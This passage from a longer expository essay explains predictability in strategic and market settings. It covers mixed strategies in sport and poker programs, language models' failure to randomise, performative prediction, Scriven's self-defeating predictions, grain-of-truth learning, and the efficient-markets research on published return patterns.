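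They then calculated each server's best reply to the receiver's current behaviour. Playing it would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%. The gains are so large partly because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. A server who goes from winning 50% of points to winning 55% goes from winning 50% of games to winning 62.3%. Most servers seemed to be choosing sensibly given slightly wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths.

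These figures assume that the receiver doesn't notice the change. The calculated strategy always chooses the same serve in the same situation, so a receiver would eventually learn it, and Anderson, Rosen and colleagues advise against using it. They found smaller but significant gains from strategies that keep some randomness and are harder to detect. Their results show only that tennis players fail to exploit some differences in win rates, not that the players are easy to predict.

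### Penalty kicks and students

In football, a penalty taker and a goalkeeper each choose a direction at almost the same moment. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose (2002) studied all 459 penalties from three years of the top French and Italian leagues. As their model predicted, kickers chose the centre more often than goalkeepers did. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) looked at 1,417 penalties and tested 22 kickers who had each taken at least 30. Only two scored at significantly different rates on the two sides, and about one would be expected by chance.

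Gauriot and colleagues point out that this kind of test is weak because a kicker rarely faces the same goalkeeper twice, and the equilibrium odds can differ for every pair. In tennis, a player serves to the same opponent for hours. Evidence from other sports is mixed. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues cite strong evidence that baseball pitchers depart from equilibrium in where they aim, as do American football teams in what they do on first down.

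Students in laboratories do much worse than professional athletes at playing mixed strategies. In 1987, Barry O'Neill had pairs of students repeatedly play a simple card game with a mixed equilibrium. Gauriot and colleagues used the 5,250 decisions to test whether the students won equally often with each card, and the test rejected this every time they ran it. Students in such experiments also fail to make each choice independently of the last.

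A forecaster can't assume that athletes who mix well in their own sport will do so in a different game. In 2008, Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional footballers played card games in the laboratory as equilibrium predicts. In 2010, Levitt, John List and David Reiley couldn't reproduce the result, and Wooders argued that the original data did not fit equilibrium either.

### Poker programs

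Computers can calculate equilibrium odds for games far too complicated for a person to solve. In poker, these include how often a player should bluff. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and Ana bets another $100 on the last round. She has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and Ben can pay $100 to see her cards or fold. If he pays, he wins $200 when she is bluffing and loses $100 when she isn't, so he is indifferent when one in three of her bets is a bluff. He would always pay if she bluffed more often than that, and if she bluffed less often, he would always fold and she would win less with her good hands. Ben has to pay half the time, or Ana would gain by always bluffing or never bluffing.

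Most strong poker programs learn such odds by playing against themselves. In one common method, the program calculates after each practice game how much more it would have earned from each action it didn't take. This difference is called regret. If Moriarty stopped at Canterbury and Holmes escaped from Dover, Moriarty's regret for not going to Dover would be 100 − (−50) = 150. The program adds up each action's regrets over many games and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their totals, ignoring negative totals. The odds it uses in any one game may be far from equilibrium, but in a two-player zero-sum game their average over many games approaches equilibrium. For poker, the program keeps separate totals for each situation that a player can distinguish, such as a particular hand after a particular series of bets.

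In 2015, Michael Bowling and others used a version of this method to nearly solve two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. An opponent who knew the full strategy of their program, Cepheus, and played the best reply to it would win on average less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand. Two years later, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of the version without fixed bet sizes.

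A player who studied Cepheus's strategy would know exactly how often it bluffs with a given hand. But the player can't see the hand, and even if they could, they might know only the probability that Cepheus would bet. The program therefore loses almost nothing when its opponents learn its entire strategy.

This safety can mean giving up large gains against a weak opponent. If Holmes always gets off at Canterbury, Moriarty averages only 40 by keeping to his equilibrium odds, but he could get 100 by going to Canterbury every time. In poker, equilibrium strategies profit from some mistakes, such as calling with hopeless hands. But to profit fully from an opponent's habits, a program has to depart from equilibrium, which gives it habits that another player could exploit. A forecaster who expects a capable agent to use equilibrium odds assumes that the agent doesn't think it can out-guess its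 opponent.

The minimax theorem also covers only two players. In 2019, the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker using similar methods, but no theorem guarantees that an equilibrium strategy is safe against several opponents.

### Language models that cannot toss a coin

Language models can fail to mix when asked to, even though they choose their words partly at random. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. Each model almost always gave the answer with the higher requested probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to answer "1" 45% of the time, did so in two of 100 separate requests. Setting the model's randomness to its maximum made almost no difference.

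When a model gave several answers in one reply, the later answers tended to correct for the earlier ones. This brought the overall share closer to the target but made the answers too regular. When Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers, each with a 15% chance of being "1", most of the models usually gave exactly one "1", although random draws would often produce none or several.

The five models tested could work out when a mixed strategy was best, but they couldn't carry it out. In a problem from genetics, the best policy was to assign a piece of genetic material to gene A with 40% probability and to gene B with 60% probability. All five models worked out these odds and then chose B nearly every time.

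Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, put newer models into a game of matching pennies with unequal prizes. One version looks like this, with Row's prize first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

Row should play Top half the time, because those odds leave Column indifferent between Left and Right. This would be true even if the $80 prize were $20. The larger prize should change only how Column plays, reducing the chance of Left from 50% to 12.5%. But in a well-known experiment with the same relative prizes, 96% of people in Row's position chose Top. When Foster let six models reason before answering, they chose Top 95% to 99.7% of the time. An opponent who expected this could always play Right and win $20 almost every time, compared with an average of $15 in equilibrium.

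Many of the models' written answers included the correct equilibrium. Foster read a sample of the answers, and in every one from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the odds and then argued for one action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it ought to toss a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

When the prize was only $20, the models nearly always chose whichever action was listed first. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so the models chose Top about half the time overall, which looked like perfect mixing. A forecaster who knew the order could have predicted almost every choice.

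Reasoning also made the models more predictable in a separate task, where Foster told them which odds to use. Qwen3.8 sometimes chose the less likely option when it answered immediately, but never did so after reasoning. When models saw their own earlier choices, most alternated much more strictly than people do. When asked for ten choices at even odds, Gemma 4 chose each option exactly five times in all 48 sequences, whereas independent coin tosses would split evenly in about 12 of them.

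Foster then let the models request random numbers. In the task with given odds, this almost solved the problem, and all six came about as close to the target as genuine random draws would. In the game, they first had to decide to use the numbers:

| Model | How often it requested numbers when Row's prize was larger | Average distance from equilibrium odds | Could an opponent profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
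| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Nearly always | 2 points | Not measurably |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 5 points | Not measurably |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 5 points | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 8 points | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% (largest prize only) | 12 points | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 19 points | Yes |

The distances are averages over all the prizes. An opponent who had studied the last four models could expect to win about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. Gemma 4 requested a number 98% of the time when the prizes were balanced, but hardly ever when Row had a large prize. When given the odds, it could follow them almost perfectly, so its difficulty was in deciding to randomise.

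These were mostly small or inexpensive models, and Foster didn't tell them that anyone was trying to predict them. Larger models, or ones that had lost a few rounds to an observant opponent, might request random numbers more often. If they did, they would win more and their next move would be harder to predict.

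## Predictions that change the behaviour they describe

Holmes had to guess what Moriarty expected, but many forecasters publish their predictions, so the people they describe can react. When a traffic service reports that a road is quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a film, it displays the film prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give these as examples of self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions. They trace the problem to Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described.

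### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which do not affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. They showed that a public forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reaction to the forecast and still be right. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts that year.

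Let f be the forecast and R(f) the result it produces, both between 0 and 1. A forecast is self-confirming if R(f) = f. At least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that the result never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. The result can't be lower than the forecast when the forecast is 0, or higher when it is 1, so without a jump the two must be equal somewhere from 0 to 1.

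For example, take a main road that drivers can avoid by using back roads. Some drivers put up with more traffic than others, and the share who take the main road is 1 − f:

| Published forecast | Drivers who take the main road |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% |

When drivers differ in how much traffic they tolerate, a published forecast of the share who will take the main road may come true only if it is 50%. If they all have the same tolerance, there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose every driver takes the main road when the forecast is below 50% and avoids it otherwise. Then either all of them take it or none do, and every published forecast is wrong.

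The first road has a self-confirming forecast because its drivers differ. If their tolerances were spread evenly between 49% and 51%, a forecast of 50% would still come true, but one of 50.5% would leave only 25% of drivers on the road. Random mistakes like those in the logit model also smooth drivers' response to the forecast. Drivers who made fewer mistakes and wanted the same thing would react more alike, so a small error in the forecast would change traffic more.

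Election results may also jump in response to a forecast. The philosopher Michael Scriven pointed out in 1965 that voters may change their minds when a forecast crosses 50%, because the predicted winner changes. Suppose a candidate has 52% support, but five percentage points of that support would switch to the opponent if the candidate were forecast to win. A forecast above 50% would produce a result of 47%, and any other forecast would produce 52%, so no forecast would be right. If only one point would switch, a forecast of 51% would be right.

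Even when a self-confirming forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know fully how people respond to a forecast, including how far they believe it. Suppose half the drivers ignore forecasts, and 80% of those take the main road. If the forecast share of drivers on the main road is f, a share 1 − f of the other half take it. The actual share is then 0.9 − f/2, and the self-confirming forecast is 60%. A forecaster who thought that every driver was listening would publish 50%, but 65% would take the main road.

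Palacio-Vera also distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding traffic, from people who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone wants to do the same as others and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome without announcing it. The announcement works like a focal point, because people use it to form expectations of one another.

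Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, so having more information doesn't always make a correct prediction possible.

### Learning from the reaction

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can publish a forecast, then publish the result as the next forecast. On the first road this never settles down, and forecasts that start at 30% alternate between 30% and 70%. If drivers reacted half as strongly, so that a forecast f led to road use of 0.75 − f/2, the forecasts would run 30%, 60%, 45%, 52.5% and so on, halving the distance to 50% each time.

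In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues extended this idea to machine learning and called it performative prediction. Training usually assumes that a model has no effect on the data it will meet. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model in use, and asked what happens when its makers keep retraining it on the latest data. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, the model settles down if

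ε < γ/β

ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its best setting, and β measures how much the slope of the error changes when the data change. Each round shrinks the distance to the final model by a factor of at least γ/(εβ). For a traffic forecaster who minimises squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. ε is 1 on the first road and 0.5 on the second.

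The final model is "performatively stable", meaning that no alternative would better fit the data it produces. A stable model can still predict poorly. Imagine a bank whose chance of failing is whatever a trusted forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 50%, the forecast is perfectly calibrated, and no other forecast would have done better for a bank with a 50% chance of failing. But its average Brier score is 0.25. Announcing either 1% or 99% would get a better score of about 0.01, though 1% would probably save the bank and 99% would probably ruin it.

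Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of predicting accurately. A forecaster can learn how people behave or steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A forecast's accuracy isn't enough to tell which has happened. Sometimes the forecaster wants the prediction to be wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it.

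Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster who may choose forecasts at random can be calibrated even if the outcome jumps instead of responding smoothly to the forecast. On the road where everyone switches at 50%, the forecaster could toss a coin each morning and publish either 49.9% or 50%. The average forecast would be 49.95% and the average use 50%. The forecasts would therefore look almost exactly right if all those near 50% were grouped together, even though the road would be full after every forecast of 49.9% and empty after every forecast of 50%.

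Perdomo's general method uses algorithms designed to stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so it can also handle drivers who react to a forecast. The forecaster saves the rules that the algorithm used in n rounds of practice and picks one at random for each new forecast. The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. But Perdomo warns that these calibrated forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes, as with the 50% forecast for the bank.

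Researchers now apply the same framework to people who react to a model for their own ends. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers attempts to change a model's decision by altering its input as little as possible, such as a spammer rewording a message to get past a filter. The filter's makers can retrain it on the new messages, but the spammer can then reword them again.

### Secret predictions

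A forecaster might avoid these problems by keeping the forecast private. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) argued that secrecy is sometimes not enough. If an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a bad record, the driver can infer that the insurer expects another accident, and may drive more carefully and prove the insurer wrong. Someone with enough information could work out the forecast even without a clue like this.

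Scriven considered an agent who has at least two options and cares more about defeating a particular predictor than about which option to take. The agent knows everything the predictor knows about the choice, and can work out what follows from it before choosing. If this information implied that the agent would take option A, the agent would work that out and take option B. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none. The predictor can still guess, but has no grounds for confidence.

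Scriven wrote that a secret prediction is still a prediction, but in this case the predictor can't make even a secret one. He thought the conclusion applied to computers as well as people, because the wish to defeat a prediction is easy to program. The conclusion doesn't require the agent's choice to be random or uncaused. Someone who learned all the facts afterwards might be able to explain the choice completely.

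If an agent avoids whatever a predictor expects it to do, an onlooker who knows the forecast can still predict the agent's choice, provided that the agent has only two options and isn't trying to defeat the onlooker as well. With 100 options, the onlooker would know only that the agent would avoid one of them. An agent with two options also can't defeat two predictors who name different ones, since one of them must be right.

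In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson pointed out a hidden assumption in the argument, that the predictor and the agent can both have enough time or computing power to finish. How much each needs depends on how much the other has. If the agent can do 1,000 steps of calculation, the predictor might need 1,001 to follow them all and reach an answer. But the agent would then need 1,002 to copy the predictor's calculation.

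There may be no way to give both the predictor and the agent enough time to finish their calculations. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction succeeds, and if the predictor can't finish, the agent has no prediction to copy. Lewis and Richardson accepted that for any given predictor there could be an agent it can't predict, and that for any given agent there could be a predictor that succeeds, but they saw no reason to believe that a single agent could defeat every predictor.

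Lewis and Richardson also considered an agent that could calculate for as long as it needed, though they denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle. If an agent could do this, a predictor could too, and the two might calculate forever without either reaching an answer.

The reply seems right, and it implies that predictability depends on relative capability, as in the Elo formula. An agent that wants to avoid prediction becomes harder to predict as it gains computing power, until it can copy the predictor's reasoning. A predictor with more computing power, or with information the agent doesn't know it has, can still predict the agent.

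### Learning from an opponent's moves

Players in a repeated game find it hard to hide their predictions because they act on them. Suppose Ana and Ben play matching pennies, and Ana wins when the coins match. If she shows tails, Ben can infer that she expected him to show tails. He may then play differently in the next round, so Ana's attempt to learn his behaviour can change it.

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players can still learn to predict each other in a game that repeats forever and in which everyone sees every action. Each player begins with probabilities for the strategies the others might be using, updates them after every round, and plays a best reply to the resulting forecast. If each player initially gave some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using, their forecasts become accurate and their play approaches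 a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth.

A small grain is enough because it limits how much a player can be surprised. Suppose Ana gives Ben's actual strategy a probability of 1%. She then gives any sequence of his moves at least a hundredth of the probability that his strategy gives it. Over the whole game, her total surprise can therefore exceed that of somebody who knew his strategy by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.64, bits, which is almost nothing per round over thousands of rounds.

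It is difficult to ensure that each player's best reply is also among the strategies the other considered possible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a case where this works, which the two bakers can illustrate. Each thinks the other will charge £4 until some unknown day, or until somebody undercuts, and £3 from then on. If Ana comes to expect a price cut soon, her best reply is to cut first. Otherwise, she keeps charging £4. Ben considered both possible. In the end, both bakers charge £4 forever or both charge £3 forever.

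If the bakers also consider tit for tat possible, this no longer holds. After a price cut, Ana may now benefit from returning to £4 first to see whether Ben follows. No strategy on their list does that, so if she does, Ben will have given her actual behaviour zero probability.

The economist John Nachbar argued that the condition is generally hard to satisfy in games like matching pennies. Suppose each player thinks the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to learn the bias. On any given day, Ana's estimate will almost certainly make one side at least slightly better for her, so she will show that side for certain. Ben will do the same, so neither player is choosing at random as the other assumes.

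### When nobody knows the other's tastes

A cleverer set of beliefs might seem to solve the problem, but Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that sometimes none will. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, describe a game of matching pennies played once a day for these prizes:

| | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana shows heads** | Ben buys Ana an ice cream | Ana buys Ben a cola |
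| **Ana shows tails** | Ana buys Ben some crisps | Ben buys Ana a milkshake |

Each player knows how much they like the prizes and how much they mind paying for them, but doesn't know either about the other player. These preferences never change. To begin with, the players care only about today's prize.

Suppose Ben has alternated tails and heads for ten days and showed heads yesterday. Ana may predict tails and show tails to match him. If Ben is a good predictor, he foresees this and shows heads to avoid a match, so Ana's prediction is wrong. Like Holmes and Moriarty, they can't both correctly predict a definite choice by the other. For both to predict well, at least one must be choosing at random, and the other must know the approximate odds.

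But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only when exactly indifferent. Suppose that buying the ice cream would cost Ben £2 and the milkshake £3, and that he values the crisps at £1 and the cola at £1.50. If he expects Ana to show heads with probability p, his average gain is:

Ben shows heads: −2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p

Ben shows tails: 1.5p − 3(1 − p) = 4.5p − 3

The two are equal only when p is 8/15, or about 53.33%. If he valued the crisps at £1.01 instead of £1, p would have to be about 53.40%.

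Ben must base his forecast on what the players have done so far. After ten days there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible histories, so his way of forecasting can produce at most about a million values of p. His tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that they make him exactly indifferent at any of those values is zero, however long they play. He therefore shows a definite side every day, as does Ana, and at least one of them predicts badly each day.

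The economist James Jordan had used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who think only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who care about the future, who might give up a prize today to influence the other player later. They showed that the players could predict each other well only if both chose at random for many rounds in a row. Their tastes would again have to satisfy an exact equation, which has probability zero.

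The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to use all their actions at random. The payoffs also include small private differences, drawn once from a continuous range. The players may use any method of learning from each other's actions, and may be more or less patient. A player learns to predict the other if the probabilities they give are nearly right in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If the private differences are small enough, then with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and their play doesn't come close to equilibrium. Foster and Young also found a weaker result for all games with finitely many players and actions. If the private differences follow a bell curve, which allows large ones, there is always some chance that a player never learns to predict.

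Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, calls the theorem an "uncertainty principle" for strategic interactions. The theorem applies to the players, and an outside observer may predict better than they can. Suppose two people play matching pennies, and each assumes the other will show heads as often as in the past and plays the best reply. The long-run share of heads then approaches its equilibrium value, so an observer could predict that share even while both players kept misjudging each other's next move. An observer who knew both players' preferences and their method could calculate every move.

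The assumption of perfect rationality matters too, because it means that a player who prefers heads by a thousandth of a penny must show heads every time. In the logit model, the same player would show heads only slightly more than half the time, and an opponent who predicted 50% would be nearly right. Removing a player's last small mistakes can therefore make the player harder for an opponent to predict in this game. The assumption that players learn only from each other's actions also matters, because if they could see each other's tastes, they could work out the equilibrium odds directly.

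### Programs that ask about themselves

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that would let programs like Holmes's and Moriarty's predict each other without endlessly running copies of each other. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein developed it from ideas by Paul Christiano. A program can query the oracle about whether some program will output 1 with a probability above a given number. That program may also use the oracle, and may even be the one making the query.

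Leike and colleagues consider a program that behaves like Scriven's agent. It queries an oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes or no would be false, but the oracle may answer at random when the true probability equals the one in the question, here one half. It says yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers. The oracle gets the probability right but cannot predict which output the program will produce.

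With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues built a class of strategies that satisfies the grain-of-truth condition. It contains every strategy a computer program can follow, as well as best replies to a wide range of beliefs about the class. When two actions have exactly equal value, the oracle breaks the tie, at random if necessary.

Leike and colleagues mainly studied players who don't know the rules of their game. A player who always takes the best-looking action may never learn the rules, because trying something new can look too dangerous. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Players who use this method approach an equilibrium.

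Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the earlier paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supply a proof. In a repeated game whose payoffs a program can calculate, players who simply play best replies to their beliefs about this class end up close to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, they come to behave as if they were randomising, although neither intends to.

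This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, whose theorem allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. The payoffs that programs can calculate form an endless list, and a number drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of being on it. Payoffs inside a computer are always on that list, so the positive result may seem more relevant to programs, although learning could take a very long time. If the players assign a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ to a strategy that needs an n-bit program, the limit on extra surprise is about n bits, which is large for a complicated opponent.

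The players also have to share one oracle, and no program can fully replace it. Leike and colleagues proved that a program can produce a series of answers that get closer and closer to those of a reflective oracle, but the program can never calculate how close it has come.

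## Efficient markets and the loss of predictability

Traders can change the price they forecast without publishing the forecast, because they buy and sell on it. Suppose a share costs £100 today and every trader learns that it will be worth £110 tomorrow. Anyone who buys at £100 will gain 10% overnight, so buyers bid the price up. They stop when buying offers only the normal return that investors require for waiting and taking risks. If that return is 0.04% a day, they stop at 110/1.0004, or about £109.96, which leaves a rise of only about 4p for tomorrow.

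Traders remove regular patterns in share prices by buying before an expected rise and selling before an expected fall until neither is left. If shares always rose on Fridays, people would buy on Thursdays, which would move the rise to Thursday, and others would then buy on Wednesdays. Miller (1979) sets out this standard argument in *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* before challenging it.

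The argument depends on competition as well as capability. A trader who alone knew about the £110 would buy slowly to keep the price down. If several traders knew, each would have to buy quickly, before the others did.

### Samuelson's theorem

Samuelson (1965, reprinted 2015), in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, turned this idea into a theorem. It is easiest to state for a futures contract, in which two people agree today on a price for something one will deliver to the other later. Let Fₜ be today's futures price for wheat, S the price of wheat on the delivery day, and Φₜ everything traders know today. If the futures price is always the best forecast of S,

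Fₜ = E[S | Φₜ]

then the expected change in the futures price is zero:

E[Fₜ₊₁ − Fₜ | Φₜ] = 0

In an efficient market, traders can't predict whether a futures price will rise or fall, because each day's price is that day's best forecast of the spot price at delivery. If traders expected to raise their forecast tomorrow, they should already have raised it today.

For example, suppose wheat will cost £200 a tonne if there is a drought and £100 if there isn't, and the chance of a drought is 30%. The futures price is £130. Tomorrow's weather report has a one-in-four chance of raising the probability of drought to 60%, and will otherwise lower it to 20%. The futures price will therefore either rise by £30 or fall by £10.

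Suppose a price has a three in four chance of falling by £10 and a one in four chance of rising by £30. A forecaster who predicts a fall will usually be right, but won't profit on average from betting on it, because one £30 loss cancels three £10 gains. The theorem establishes only that the average change is zero, so the direction may still be predictable.

The theorem also allows the price of wheat itself to follow a pattern, such as falling after every harvest. Traders know about the harvest, so the futures price already reflects its effect.

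Samuelson also covered prices that grow at a constant average rate r, so that E[Pₜ₊₁ | Φₜ] = (1 + r)Pₜ. For shares, r includes a risk premium, the extra return investors want for accepting risk. In reality the premium may change. If investors want a larger one during recessions, a forecaster can correctly predict higher average returns at those times without having found an easy profit. Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, notes that the expected price change in a competitive market need not be zero.

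In *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1970) reported that large daily price changes tend to follow other large changes, although their direction looks random. A forecaster can therefore predict a day of large price changes without knowing whether prices will rise or fall.

### Testing whether a market is efficient

Fama called a market efficient if its prices fully reflect the available information, and sorted tests of efficiency by the information involved. Weak-form tests use only past prices. Semi-strong tests add other public information, such as company earnings. Strong-form tests check whether some investors have information that others lack and that prices don't yet reflect. He found no important evidence against efficiency in the first two kinds of test and only limited evidence against it in the third.

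Fama measured the correlation between one day's price change and the next for 30 large American companies from about 1957 to 1962. It averaged 0.026, so someone who always expected the next change to have the same sign as the last would be right about 51% of the time.

Even this slight pattern could produce profits before trading costs. Some rules bought a share once it had risen about 1% from a recent low and sold it once it had fallen by the same percentage from a recent high. Before costs, they earned more than simply holding the shares. But they traded so often that fees of 0.1% for each purchase and sale, the minimum even for members of the exchange, eliminated the advantage.

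Assuming that traders are rational therefore helps with some market forecasts. We can predict that traders will try to make money, and that a simple rule based on past prices probably won't earn easy profits after costs. Both forecasts become more reliable as traders become more capable. But as traders find and use more patterns, fewer remain to help a forecaster predict the next price change.

It is hard to tell whether a remaining pattern in returns is a pricing mistake. Suppose the shares of small companies earn 3% a year more than those of large ones. Traders may have overlooked a bargain, or they may know about the difference and consider it fair payment for extra risk. To tell which, we need a model of how much extra return investors want for each kind of risk. Every test of market efficiency therefore also tests such a model, a difficulty economists call the joint-hypothesis problem.

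Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* illustrates this with the Capital Asset Pricing Model, in which a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the whole market. If the data contradict the model and market efficiency taken together, we can't tell which of the two is wrong. In his memoir, *My Life in Finance*, Fama concludes that nobody can test efficiency on its own. A forecaster has the same difficulty with Brown's holiday in Nevada, because a choice that looks like a mistake may serve a goal the forecaster doesn't know about.

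### Why some predictability must remain

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that prices can't reflect all information if information is costly. Suppose traders can pay £1,000 for research on a share. If the price already reflected the research, nobody would pay for it. But if nobody paid, the price could not reflect it, and a trader who did pay could profit.

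Research can still be worth paying for because prices also move for unrelated reasons, such as people selling shares to buy a house. This noise means that traders who don't pay for the research can't watch the price and work out exactly what it found. Some traders then pay and others don't, until both groups do equally well. Grossman and Stiglitz called the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

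They solved one version exactly. When some traders pay and others don't, the typical errors in their forecasts of the share's return satisfy

error using only the price / error using the research = eᵃᶜ

where c is the cost of the research and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If a is 0.0001 per pound and the research costs £1,000, forecasts based on the price alone have errors about 10.5% larger. If better analysts could do the same research for £100, the gap would shrink to 1%. More capable traders can therefore make prices more informative, but some gap remains as long as research costs anything.

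The amount of noise does not appear in this formula. More noise makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it until prices are as informative as before. But with no noise at all, the market breaks down. The economist Fischer Black (1986) wrote that noise makes financial markets imperfect but also makes them possible, because without it people would trade individual shares very little.

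### What happens to published patterns

As a student, Fama had a job inventing ways to forecast the stock market. His schemes always worked on the data he had used to design them but never on new data. A pattern may therefore disappear either because traders have started to use it or because it was never real.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tried to separate these explanations. They took 97 patterns from 80 published studies. For most of them, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares that should do best and selling short the fifth that should do worst. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which pays off if their price falls.) On average, a study appeared in print 56 months after its data ended, and during that gap fewer traders would have known about the pattern:

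| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.582% | – |
| After those years but before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimates compare each pattern's returns with its own earlier returns, so the falls differ slightly from those in the simple averages. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that chance patterns could explain, because some traders probably saw early drafts. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to trading after publication. In support, they found that people traded the affected shares more after publication, and that more of the return survived where the shares were risky or hard to trade.

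Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, cast doubt on the role of publication. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios for any that had predicted returns, without requiring a theory or a published study. About half of the predictability remained after the original period, much as it does for published patterns, and it faded at a similar speed. Journals may therefore not be drawing traders to the patterns. But traders can run the same searches, so competition among them could still be causing the predictability to fade.

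Momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently outperformed others to keep outperforming them, is the best-known pattern that seemed to persist after publication. McLean and Pontiff cite a 2001 paper in which Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman found that momentum returns had grown since their 1993 study. This looks like a clear failure of weak-form efficiency, because anyone can look up past prices.

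Momentum may have survived because it is risky. The economist John Cochrane argued in 1999 that if a pattern is payment for risk, it should survive even when everyone knows about it. But Chen and colleagues found that the patterns journals had attributed to risk did worse than the others after the original period, which counts against risk as a general explanation. Momentum may also have survived partly by luck, since among 97 patterns a few would probably do better after publication by chance. McLean and Pontiff cite a 2003 paper by William Schwert in which two other famous patterns had stopped being useful to investors. On average, patterns based only on prices and trading data also faded more than others, so momentum is an exception.

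### Language models that read the news

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked GPT-4 whether headlines about 4,123 American companies were good or bad for each company's share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended. On 93% of days, shares of companies whose overnight news GPT-4 rated good did better in the market's first reaction than shares of those whose news it rated bad. But nobody who waited for the headline could profit from that reaction, because prices had already moved when trading opened.

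Prices then tended to keep moving the same way, though much less reliably. A strategy of buying shares with good news at the opening price and selling short those with bad news made money on 58% of days and earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs. Costs of 0.2% for each purchase and sale made it unprofitable, because it replaced nearly all its holdings, both bought and shorted, every day.

More capable models found more of this remaining pattern. Lopez-Lira and Tang measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much returns vary. It was 2.97 for GPT-4, 1.66 for GPT-3.5, and negative for GPT-1 and GPT-2. The models found almost no pattern after earnings reports, which traders seem to understand at once, but found more after news that is harder to interpret, such as company insiders buying or selling shares.

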